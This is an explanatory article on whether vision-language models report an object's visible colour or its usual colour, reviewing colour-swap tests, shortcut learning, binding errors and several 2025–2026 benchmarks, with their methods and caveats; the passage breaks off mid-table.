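# Why vision-language models may miss colour changes, and how to test whether they rely on object identity

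## What a colour swap can show about a model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image, including simple ones such as what colour an object is. A colour swap is an edit that changes the colour of one object and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Researchers use colour swaps to test whether a model's answers about colour come from the image or from what the model learned in training about that kind of object.

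A model can be tested with a photograph of a red strawberry on a white background and a copy that is identical except that the strawberry is blue. The model receives each picture separately, with the question "What colour is this strawberry?" The right answer is "red" for the original and "blue" for the copy. The example comes from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of such pairs called Visual CounterFact.

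The answer to the first picture is almost useless as evidence, since a model that used the visible colour and one that only associated strawberries with red would both answer "red". The second picture is more useful. If the model answers "blue", the visible colour affected the answer, at least for this picture and this wording, though the model might still fail with a paler blue or a smaller strawberry. If it answers "purple", the edit made some difference, since recall alone would have given "red". The shade may lie near the border between two colour names, or the model may have used a degraded form of the colour information. If it answers "red", it has repeated its first answer and also named the usual colour of strawberries. People find this result striking, but it is the hardest of the three to interpret.

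### From pixels to a colour word

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a modern vision-language model into an image encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them.

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue intensity, so the input contains colour explicitly. A common type of encoder cuts the grid into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side. Each patch then holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The encoder multiplies the numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, and adds information about the patch's position. Further layers then update each patch's vector with information from all the others. The resulting vectors mix local detail (this patch is blue) with wider content (this patch is part of a strawberry), and need not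 keep colour in a separate channel.

The connector turns the encoder's output into visual tokens, the vectors through which the image reaches the language model. LLaVA, an early open VLM, has about the simplest connector possible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, write it as H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output, W is a learned matrix, and H is a sequence of visual tokens of the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. They first trained W alone, then W together with the language model, and kept the encoder frozen throughout. The encoder therefore never learned from questions about colour. What it preserves about colour comes from its earlier training as part of CLIP, which learned to give matching images and captions similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors.

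Newer designs keep the same three parts but change the details. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model in which a small network compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token. The model also adds features from three different depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so less processed visual information reaches the language model more directly. Training adjusts only the connector at first, then all three parts together on data that include VQA. Colour information may therefore weaken at different points in different models, and a finding about one architecture may not apply to another.

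The language model produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far and the visual tokens. With a one-word answer, the strawberry test comes down to two numbers:

p("blue" | question, visual tokens) and p("red" | question, visual tokens)

The model's answer depends on both the visual tokens and the language model's weights, which hold associations from training, such as "strawberry" with "red". Training determines how much each counts, but only as far as the training examples require.

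### Two rules that agree on ordinary photographs

An object's identity is the category it belongs to, such as strawberry or car. An attribute is a property that can vary while the category stays the same, such as colour, size or material. The usual colour of a category, which many papers call the canonical colour, is the colour most of its members have, such as red for strawberries. It is a fact about the category, not about any one photograph. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) draws the same distinction with bananas, which a model can have learned are yellow even if the picture it is given contains no yellow. Many categories, such as cars, have no usual colour.

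A model's prior is the probability it assigns to each answer given only the question, without the image. For the strawberry question, the prior strongly favours "red", which is also the correct answer for most photographs of strawberries.

A model could follow either of two rules to name a strawberry's colour. Under the first, it locates the strawberry and names the colour visible on its surface. Under the second, it recognises the object as a strawberry and names the usual colour of strawberries. The two rules almost always give the same answer on ordinary photographs. The second is called the object-identity shortcut, which means answering a question about an attribute from the object's category without using the visible attribute.

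*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions, unlike the solution the designers intended. In one of its examples, rats used the smell of paint to find their way through a maze. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in the colour of the walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

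A model that answers with an object's usual colour can get the object's category from the question or from the image. "What colour is this strawberry?" names the fruit, so a model could answer "red" without the picture. If the question is only "What colour is this?", the model would first have to recognise the strawberry from its shape, seeds and leaves. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, similarly distinguish shortcuts that use only the question from shortcuts that combine the question with something in the image. They searched a large VQA training set for simple rules that predict the answer. One rule gives "green" whenever the question contains "what", "color" and "plant". Another gives "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. The second rule uses the image, so a test that only checks whether a model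 needs the picture would miss it. Such a test would also miss a model that recognises a strawberry by its shape and then ignores its surface.

Separating the two rules requires pictures on which they give different answers, and more ordinary photographs won't provide them. A colour swap can, by producing a counterfactual image, meaning an edited image that differs from the original in one chosen respect. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, sort such edits by how they should affect the right answer. An invariant edit leaves the answer unchanged, such as removing a bystander when the question is about a surfboard. A covariant edit changes the answer in a predictable way. They applied covariant edits to counting, removing one of n objects so that the answer should drop to n − 1, and named colour questions as another suitable case.

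A colour swap counts as covariant only if people agree that the object now has the new colour, and they may not if part of it is unchanged. A blue strawberry, for example, usually keeps its green leaves. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) took black-and-white line drawings, coloured anything from none to all of the object's pixels, and asked "What color is the [OBJECT] in the image?" When coloured and white pixels are about equal in number, the answer is a matter of judgement. A swap that covers only half the fruit would therefore leave it unclear whether "blue" was the right answer.

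### Three kinds of question

The same edit can be covariant for one question and invariant for another. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, shows why. Each question comes with a small program that computes its answer. The program for a question about an object's colour ends by looking up the colour and returning it. The program for "How many red things are there?" is count(filter_color(red, scene())), which takes everything in the scene, keeps the red things and counts them. This program uses colour to select objects, but its output is a number. For other questions, such as one about an object's shape, the program may contain no colour step.

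| Question | Edit | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is this strawberry? | red strawberry becomes blue | red | blue |
| How many red cars are there? | one of three red cars becomes blue | 3 | 2 |
| How many red cars are there? | a white car becomes black | 3 | 3 |
| What fruit is this? | red strawberry becomes blue | strawberry | strawberry |
| What colour are most strawberries? | red strawberry becomes blue | red | red |

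If a model correctly names the colour of an object before the edit and gives the same answer after the object's colour is changed, the second answer is wrong.

When a question uses colour to pick out objects, an edit can change the correct answer only if it moves an object into or out of that set. If the question is about red cars, painting a red car blue can change the answer, but painting a white car black can't. Even then, the correct answer may stay the same. The answer to "Is there a red car?" is still "yes" if one of two red cars turns blue. The test procedure in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) has to allow for this, because an answer may remain valid when enough unedited evidence still supports it. Counting questions are also harder to interpret, because a model whose count stays at three may have missed the new colour, or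 may have seen it and miscounted the cars.

With "What fruit is this?" an unchanged answer is what a good model should give. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, built a test on exactly this expectation. They chose questions whose answers don't depend on colour and made nine recoloured versions of each picture, shifting the hue of the whole image, of the region the question concerned, or of the largest unrelated region. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and on all nine variants. Holding to one answer through every recolouring thus earns full marks in their robustness test and a failure in the strawberry test. A rate of unchanged answers pooled over all sorts of questions would mean very little. (The fruit question does assume that shape is enough to identify the fruit. A lemon turned green is a less happy choice than a strawberry turned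 blue.)

The last row of the table is most likely to cause trouble because it contains the word "colour" but doesn't depend on the colour in the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed models a blue strawberry and asked both "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses a similar pair, with one question ending in "here" and the other in "usually". "Red" is the wrong answer to the first question in each pair but the right answer to the second, so a sloppily worded question can make a correct answer look like a failure.

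### Several routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose the wording is clear and the strawberry is plainly blue, but the model outputs "red". The object-identity shortcut would explain this answer, but so would several other things.

The colour may never have reached the language model in usable form. The strawberry may have been too small, or the encoder or connector may have discarded its hue, leaving the language model with little to use except its prior. The answer "red" still comes from object identity, but the fault occurs before the language model. Such a model might answer "blue" if the strawberry filled the frame, whereas a model that ignored visible colour would not.

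The model may also register the colour but attach it to the wrong object. When a scene contains several objects, assigning each attribute to the object that has it is called binding. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) illustrates it with two images, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes scenes with two codes. The feature code lists which features occur anywhere in the scene, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For red, blue, square and circle, both images have the feature code [1, 1, 1, 1]. The object code lists which combinations occur. In the order red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle, the first image has [1, 0, 0, 1] and the second has [0, 1, 1, 0]. A model with only the feature code has registered every colour correctly but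 can't determine which shape is red. If the blue strawberry is next to a red cup, such a model may answer "red" without relying on what strawberries usually look like.

Other causes have little to do with this strawberry. A model may favour "red" as an answer to colour questions about any object. It may treat a question about this strawberry as one about strawberries in general. The required answer format may also interfere, for instance when the model must choose a single word from a fixed list that lacks a good name for the new shade. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a VLM's final answer mixes visible evidence, object recognition, priors about usual colour and output formatting. Johnson and colleagues had already criticised VQA benchmarks in 2016 for conflating several sources of error.

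After a colour swap, a model's answer can be unchanged, prior-following, or both. An unchanged answer is the same as the one the model gave before the edit. A prior-following answer wrongly names the object's usual colour when the image shows another. For the red strawberry turned blue, "red" is both. If a red car turns blue and the model still says "red", the answer is unchanged but doesn't follow a prior, because cars have no usual colour. If an unripe, whitish strawberry turns blue and the model's answer moves from "white" to "red", the answer has changed but still follows the prior. Reliance on object identity predicts the strawberry errors but not the car error, so a test of this shortcut needs both objects that have a usual colour and objects that don't.

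## How often models fail to report a changed colour

When researchers recolour a whole object and ask directly what colour it is, most vision-language models name the new colour most of the time. Models have failed far more often in several other tests, but those tests also used different pictures, questions and scoring. Drawings with little or no colour give the clearest sign that models fall back on an object's usual colour.

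### Fully recoloured objects

Golovanevsky and colleagues tested three models, each with about seven billion parameters, on the 575 colour pairs in Visual CounterFact. Each question asked for the colour of "this" object.

| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on recoloured copies | Gap, in pictures out of 575 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.1% | 81.7% | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2% | 83.7% | 9 |
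| Janus Pro-7B | 86.8% | 82.6% | 24 |

The models got 16 to 18% of the recoloured copies wrong, but they also got 13 to 18% of the originals wrong, where recalling the usual colour would have been enough. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that the errors were typically disagreements over close hues, such as gold against orange or yellow. Such errors are unlikely to hide cases where a model answered with the object's usual colour, because the researchers chose new colours that were clearly distinct from the old ones.

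The gap between originals and copies therefore measures the effect of the swap better than the raw error rate does, and it is small. But the gap is a net figure. Some objects' colours probably became easier to name after the edit (for example, when a tan object turned bright blue), and each of those would cancel out an object for which the model gave the usual colour instead of the new one. Only comparing the answers for each pair would separate the two effects.

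*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports a 2026 repeat of the test with 469 recoloured images from the same dataset and five models: Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes (3 and 7 billion parameters), LLaVA-NeXT 7B, and PaliGemma in two sizes (3 and 10 billion). All five named the new colour in at least 86% of cases. The largest drop in accuracy between originals and recoloured copies was 7.3 points, from 93.4% to 86.1%. The finding thus holds across several families of small open models. Both studies used pictures from the same dataset, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about other kinds of picture, such as a crowded kitchen or a badly lit street.

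Carragher, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *KOALA*, used more varied scenes. They took colour and shape questions from WebQA, an existing question-answering dataset, and changed the colour or shape of the object each question was about. They found that models, including LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL, still gave the answer that fitted the original picture about 20% of the time, and concluded that the models were largely robust to these edits. Further training on edited pictures lowered this rate by about four percentage points for Phi-3 but did not improve it for LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2-VL.

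The 20% figure is rough. When two people checked a sample of 100 of these edits, the new label matched the picture in only 76% of cases. Where an edit had failed, the original answer may still have been correct, so some of the 20% may not be errors. However, Carragher and colleagues kept an edited picture only if Qwen2-VL judged that the colour or shape had changed. This removed edits that Qwen2-VL could not detect and probably inflated its score.

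The measure also counts any unchanged answer, whatever the object. One example concerns the colour of a horse, and horses, like cars, have no usual colour for a model to assume. A model that still gives the horse's old colour may have missed the edit or seen the original photograph in training.

In the same study, Carragher and colleagues also removed objects altogether. For example, they erased the bat from a picture of a child holding one and asked what the child was holding. The correct response is that the picture does not show it. Before further training, no model gave this kind of response more than 30% of the time. Invented answers were more likely when the rest of the scene offered many hints, which suggests that the models were using the surroundings.

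The results for colour changes and removed objects came from different questions and scoring, so they don't show that models detect a new colour far more reliably than a missing object. The removal edits used yes/no questions and general questions about a scene, while the colour edits used questions about colour. After a removal, any answer that didn't acknowledge that the information was missing counted as wrong, whether or not it repeated the original answer. A fair comparison would ask the same colour question after making each edit to the same object. If a model still answered "red" when a strawberry was turned blue, but not when a blue plum replaced it, that would suggest that the answer came from the object's category.

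### Tests with much higher failure rates

The lowest colour scores come from *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, ContraSense, consists of computer-generated pictures that defy expectation, such as a purple lion or a cat larger than a house. Models answered multiple-choice questions with five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Lin and colleagues selected a set of colour questions because their answers ran against expectation. On these, seven of the eight models scored between 27 and 35%, including GPT-4o (32%) and GPT-4.1 (35%), while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46%.

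Qwen2.5-VL-7B is also one of the five models in the 2026 repeat of Visual CounterFact, where it named the new colour at least 86% of the time. Because the model is the same, the drop from at least 86% to 46% must come from differences between the tests.

The colour scores are low partly because the selected questions were hard. For the benchmark as a whole, Lin and colleagues define a score that counts a picture only if the model answers all six questions about it correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 60% by that definition, so it must have answered at least 60% of all the colour questions correctly, compared with 35% of the selected ones. The eight colour scores are all whole percentages and, together with the overall scores, are consistent with a set of exactly 100 colour questions. With so few questions, chance alone can move a score of 30% by about nine points in either direction.

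The answer format also caused errors unrelated to what the images showed. Most of the models favoured the early options and avoided the last. On a scale where 1 means no preference for a letter, one Gemini model scored 1.72 for A and 0.25 for E. When the scoring program found no letter in a response, it recorded A.

On the selected questions about what an object was, the same eight models scored between 19 and 48%. A model has to recognise a lion before it can answer with the usual colour of lions, so widespread failure on these questions makes reliance on object identity a less natural explanation for the colour errors. Every picture also contains at least two kinds of object, so a model could assign one object's colour to another. Lin and colleagues suggest either faulty binding of this kind or interference from priors. Their analysis of wrong answers can't distinguish between these explanations,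 because it tracks which letter a model chose and the letters stand for different colours in different questions.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, recorded what kind of wrong answer each model gave. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, pairs ordinary pictures with edited ones in five domains. The domain of common objects, with 348 edits to 58 original pictures, is the closest to a colour swap. The average accuracy of eight models in that domain fell from 85.7% on the originals to 53.9% on the edited pictures. The models gave the usual answer instead of the visible one in 45.5% of cases, and only 0.6% of responses were wrong or unclear in some other way. Accuracy fell further, from 66.1% to 29.5%, for fashion items with altered logos and patterns.

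This is weaker evidence that models follow their priors than it first appears, because in the main version of the test the prompt described the usual state of affairs before asking the question. A model told what basketballs normally look like, and then asked about an odd one, may fail because it gives too much weight to the prompt. Sun and colleagues chose this wording as a stress test, and they caution that it doesn't represent all ordinary use. The format also partly explains why so few errors were of other kinds. Some questions were yes/no, and the multiple-choice ones set the visible answer against the usual one, so a model that answered wrongly had few options other than the usual answer. The test also mixes colour changes with other edits, and there is no separate score for colour.

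Models varied widely around the average. On edited common objects, GPT-5 was right 85.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 67.3%, while Gemma-3-27B was right 21.6% of the time and gave the usual answer in 77.4% of cases. GPT-5 did worse on the originals (72.6%), so expecting the usual answer can't explain all the errors in this test.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a better view would help. Supplying an enlarged crop of the edited region raised average accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points, and showing the original next to the edited picture and asking for a comparison raised it by 12.6 points. The crop removed few of the errors, which suggests that the models did not fail mainly because the edits were too small to make out. Averaged over all five domains, crops raised accuracy by 7.3 points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 together but lowered it by 3.6 points for the six open models.

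*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent commercial models in any of these comparisons. In May 2026, it tested 24 models on 687 pairs of pictures, most of them computer-drawn puzzles and the rest adapted from a set of mathematics problems. Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, but a small edit changes the right answer. The "attribute" edits alter a colour, shape, printed label or number. The table shows how eight of the models did on those edits. Its last column gives the share of pairs in which the model returned the same answer for both pictures, counting only pairs in which it got at least one right.

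| Model | Year | Both pictures right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 20.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 12.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 19.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 53.8% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 74.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 86.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 90.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2026 | 90.5% | 3.4% |

Repeat rates have changed a lot over two years. All eight models in ContraSense date from 2025 or earlier, and two of them, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are at the top of this table, with repeat rates above 60%. The failures reported in ContraSense are therefore a poor guide to how a model from mid-2026 would behave.

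Repeating an answer in VisualFLIP also differs from calling a blue strawberry red. The puzzles ask, for example, which of several options matches a rotated shape, and rotated shapes have no usual colour. Nor does a repeated answer always mean that the model missed the edit. A model that couldn't solve the puzzles and always chose option B would sometimes be right by luck, and would give the same answer after every edit. This probably explains some of the high rates among weaker models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated its answer in 61% of the attribute pairs that counted, yet it has little trouble naming the colour of a single recoloured object on a white background. The puzzles take several steps, and reading the colour or label is only one of them.

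As a check, Zhu and colleagues also edited parts of the picture that had no bearing on the answer. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after only 2% of these edits, but GPT-5-mini did so after 40%. A changed answer from GPT-5-mini is therefore weak evidence that it used the edited detail.

The rates also depend on whether the model sees both pictures in the same conversation. The rates in the table come from separate requests, so the model had no record of its earlier answer. When Zhu and colleagues showed the original and then the edited picture in one conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 41.3% of attribute pairs, up from 3.4%. (The two rates have slightly different bases, so the comparison is approximate.) Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 61.7% to 8.5%. If someone uploads a photograph, asks about it, and then uploads a recoloured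 version, a wrong answer may therefore be due more to the conversation than to the object.

### Whether worked examples help

None of these tests shows whether a model that misses a new colour was unable to read it or read it but gave a different answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by giving models worked examples. Their colour task uses pictures of animals in normal and abnormal colours. A model either answered without examples or first received 16 other pictures from the task, each with its question and correct answer. The examples mixed normally and abnormally coloured animals where possible, with the answers spread evenly over the colour names.

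| Qwen3-VL model | Change on recoloured animals, in points | Change on ordinary animals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | +0.3 | +6.2 |
| 8 billion | +6.7 | +3.3 |
| 32 billion | +15.3 | −3.8 |
| 235 billion | +18.9 | +2.3 |

The largest model's gain of 18.9 points means that it scored at most 81.1% without help, so it missed at least 18.9% of the recoloured animals. The 32-billion-parameter model missed at least 15%. Models many times larger than those in the Visual CounterFact studies therefore still made a good number of mistakes on a direct colour question.

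Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights or its image encoder. When examples corrected an answer, the encoder must therefore already have been passing on enough information about the colour. This counts against the encoder having lost the colour, at least for the pictures on which the two large models improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could read the colour but a learned expectation had been overriding it.

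The examples could have helped in simpler ways. They show which colour names are accepted, which would settle the choice between similar hues, and they show that animals in this test may be any colour. Wang and colleagues argue that if the models had only learned the format, their performance should have improved as much on ordinary pictures as on recoloured ones, and for the two large models it didn't. This argument is reasonable, but somewhat weaker where performance on ordinary pictures had little room to improve. Across all five of their tasks together, the 235-billion-parameter model was already near the ceiling on ordinary pictures before it saw any examples. Recoloured animals may also require colour names that are seldom used for ordinary animals.

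The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on recoloured animals barely changed. Wang and colleagues found that small models did about as well when the answers in the examples were shuffled. Such a model makes almost no use of the examples' content, so its failure to improve doesn't show that it can't read the colours.

### Why counting results do not carry over to colour

Some of the most striking failures are in counting, such as counting the legs of an animal that has one too many. In PriVE-Bench, average accuracy on counting fell from 83.1% on the original pictures to 17.0% on the edited ones, and models gave the usual number in 77.9% of cases. Accuracy fell far less for common objects. Wang and colleagues also found that counting was the hardest of their five tasks. Worked examples raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 32.6 points on altered animals but lowered it by 7 points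 on normal ones.

A model's failure rate for counting can't be used to estimate its failure rate for colour. To count legs, a model has to find every leg and keep track of them, and an extra leg changes only a small part of the picture. A colour swap changes the object's whole surface, and any patch of that surface is enough to answer the question. The gap between the two kinds of task also varies between models. In VisualFLIP, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 43.2% of the counting pairs and 74.0% of the attribute pairs, while GPT-5.5 solved about 86% of both.

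### Drawings with little or no colour

A full colour swap gives the strongest visible evidence of a changed colour. Nemitz and colleagues weakened that evidence step by step, using line drawings of 220 objects and 25 plain shapes, such as circles and pentagons, each at several levels of colouring from 0 to 100%. The objects got either their usual colour, such as red for an ant, or an unusual one, such as blue for a strawberry. The shapes served as a comparison because they have no usual colour. The full dataset, Graded Color Attribution, contains about 20,000 images.

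The study tested five models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) and 173 people with no diagnosed colour-vision deficiency. Each person judged the colour of 90 drawings from a smaller selection.

When more than 55% of a drawing was coloured, both models and people named that colour nearly every time, even when it was unusual for the object. For example, they answer "blue" for a strawberry drawing that is entirely blue. This agrees with Visual CounterFact and extends its result to larger and newer models.

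People and models differ when less of the object is coloured. With 20% of the object coloured, about 70% of the human answers were still "white", whether or not the colour was usual for the object. At the same level, each of the five models named the colour for most objects that had their usual colour, such as red for an apple.

At 0%, where there is no colour to see, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B still named a colour for 15 to 25% of the objects. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and neither did any of the people. None of the models named a colour for empty shapes such as circles and pentagons. A general tendency to avoid answering "white", or to name some colour whenever the question mentions colour, would have affected the shapes too. The colours the models named for objects such as apples and ants must therefore have come from the kind of object shown.

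The results for partly coloured objects are harder to interpret. When a strawberry had a few blue patches, the models tended to answer "blue" at levels of coverage where people still answered "white", and they did this more readily for objects than for shapes. The strawberry's usual colour can't directly explain this, because models that only fell back on usual colours should have answered "red", or else "white". Nemitz and colleagues suggest that recognising an object activates knowledge of its usual colour, which interferes with the judgement even when the visible colour is different. A simpler possibility is that models treat the white parts of a recognisable object as blank paper, and so report whatever colour has been added.

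Another measurement by Nemitz and colleagues helps to separate these ideas. They asked each model to state what share of an object's pixels must have a colour before the object counts as that colour. They then measured how far the model's answers departed from its stated rule, averaged over all levels of colouring. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Shapes |
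|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

GPT-5 makes hardly more errors on objects in unusual colours than on shapes, and its extra errors occur when the colour is normal for the object. This would be expected if the model's prior about the object's colour adds to faint visual evidence. Qwen3.5-9B has nearly the same error rate for normally and unusually coloured objects, and both rates are well above its rate for shapes, which looks more like an effect of recognisable objects in general. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 show both effects. One explanation will probably not fit all five models.

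The object drawings contain more ink than the shapes. Before any colouring, about 34% of the pixels in an object drawing were non-white, compared with 14% for the shapes. Nemitz and colleagues therefore compared objects in their usual colours with shapes that had a similar density of marks. The models still broke their own rules more often on the objects, by 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 24 to 32 points for the others. People broke theirs 2 points less often on the objects, a difference that could easily have been chance.

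Misjudging the amount of colour explains some of the early colour answers, though not in every model. When asked what percentage of an object's pixels had a given colour, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B guessed too high, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini came close to the true figure. GPT-5-mini answered "red" for a mostly white apple even though it could estimate the red area accurately. People's answers didn't match their stated rules either. Those who gave a rule before the test said that about 60% of an object should have the colour, but they switched from "white" at about 33%. They did this for both objects and shapes, which fits people's common tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers.

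Two features of the method limit how well the percentages apply to ordinary use. The people chose from three buttons, one marked "white", which may have made that answer easier to give, whereas the models had to come up with the word themselves. The models also had to work out their rule about pixels before or after naming the colour, and the published rates average the results of four such prompts. A plain colour question could give a higher or lower rate.

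The prompt can change a model's answer in a single case. Nemitz and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose answers were closest to those of humans, responded to an apple that was 10% red. It answered "red" under two of the prompts, in one case after describing the apple as "predominantly white", and "white" under the other two.

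## How training data can teach a model to infer colour from the object

A model can learn to answer "red" for strawberries because that answer is nearly always right in its training data. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, usually −log p for each question, where p is the probability the model gave the correct answer. The penalty depends only on p, so it is the same whether the model used the fruit's visible colour or recognised it as a strawberry.

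Suppose a training set contains 951 questions about the colour of strawberries, and the right answer is "red" for 950 of them and "blue" for one. A model that ignores the visible colour does best by giving "red" a probability of 950/951 every time. Its average penalty (log loss, using natural logarithms) is about 0.008. If half the cars in the same data are red and half are blue, a model that ignores their visible colour has an average penalty of at least log 2, or about 0.69. Learning to read the visible colour can remove the whole penalty in both cases, but the reduction per question is about 84 times larger for cars.

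However, what a model learns about reading colour from cars, shirts and walls can carry over to strawberries, which is presumably why most models can name the colour of a fully blue strawberry. A model can learn to read colour from ordinary training data, but these data rarely include objects whose visible colour differs from their usual colour, so training does little to teach the model which one to report when they differ.

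### The object's name in the question

The wording of a question can favour an answer before the model uses the picture. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues introduced VQA-CP ("CP" stands for "changing priors"), a test of how far models rely on such cues. They pooled the questions of an existing dataset and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. For example, all questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group, whether they concern dogs or plates. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the first version, "white" and "red" are common answers to colour questions in the training set, but "black" is the most common in the test set.

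A program that always gave the most common training answer for each type of question scored 35.1% on the original dataset and 8.4% on VQA-CP. Models that used the picture also scored much lower on VQA-CP. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, fell from 61.0% to 34.4% after it was retrained on that split.

This is good evidence that the models of the time relied on the wording of questions, but VQA-CP doesn't quite test the strawberry rule. Its groups don't depend on the object, so a model can fail by favouring "white" for everything. The test is also unusually harsh, because a model may have to answer "black" to a type of question that never had that answer in training. Colour questions also have no separate score. They fall under "other", where MCB's accuracy dropped less, from 52.2% to 39.9%.

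Some of the rules that Dancette and colleagues mined in 2021 depend on a particular word. For each training question, they recorded its words, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. A program then searched for combinations that often occurred together. A rule's support is the number of examples that meet its conditions, and its confidence is the share of those examples for which its answer is right.

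One rule gives "white" whenever a question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow". It had a support of 95 and a confidence of 90.6% in the training set, and it was right for 95.7% of the 92 matching validation questions. One of the exceptions is about the colour of a snow suit, which is pink. The rule fails because it matches words without regard to how they fit together. A model that parsed the question correctly but relied on usual colours wouldn't necessarily make this mistake, since snow suits have no usual colour.

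### The object in the picture

Most of the rules that Dancette and colleagues found use the image. Of about 1.12 million rules, some 50,000 use only words and 77,000 use only detected objects, while about a million combine the two. Many of these are near-duplicates. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of 667 training examples, but it fails on a picture that contains a racket when the question is about the soccer field in the background.

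The VQA-CE test consists of 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. UpDown, a model that represents a picture as a set of detected objects, got 33.9% of these right, compared with 76.7% of the questions where at least one rule gave the right answer. Some of this gap would probably exist even if the model used no shortcuts, since questions on which every rule fails tend to be unusual in other ways.

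Thirty-one validation questions contained the words "sport", "this" and "what" and were paired with an image containing a skateboard. UpDown and a second model, VilBERT, answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including four where that was wrong. A model that received only the question mostly answered "baseball", so the wording alone doesn't explain the answer "skateboarding". However, Dancette and colleagues picked out this rule because the models' answers matched it so closely, and only the four wrong answers distinguish the shortcut from reading the image correctly. None of the closely matching rules they list concerns colour.

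Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a benchmark called VQA-VS with nine test sets, each aimed at a different cue or combination of cues. To find the object in a picture that is most closely tied to the answer, they calculated the mutual information between each object o and the correct answer a:

MI(o, a) = log [ f(o, a) / ( f(o) × f(a) / K ) ]

Here f(o) is the number of examples whose image contains the object, f(a) is the number with that answer, f(o, a) is the number with both, and K is the total number of examples. The denominator is the number of examples expected to have both if the object and the answer were unrelated. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples show a banana and 500 have the answer "yellow". About 5 would have both by chance. If 60 do, the ratio is 12 and the mutual information is log 12, or about 2.5. The object with the highest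 mutual information becomes the example's key object. Applying the same formula to the words of the question gives a keyword.

Si and colleagues then grouped the test questions by cue. One group might contain every question that begins "what color" and has the keyword "banana", where the answer is usually "yellow". From the groups with lopsided answers, they kept the questions with rare answers. The table gives the accuracy of UpDown and of LXMERT, a model with broader training on images and text.

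| Test questions | UpDown | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 65.2% | 72.2% |
| Rare answers, given the opening words and keyword | 55.3% | 63.2% |
| Rare answers, given the opening words and key object | 46.5% | 53.5% |

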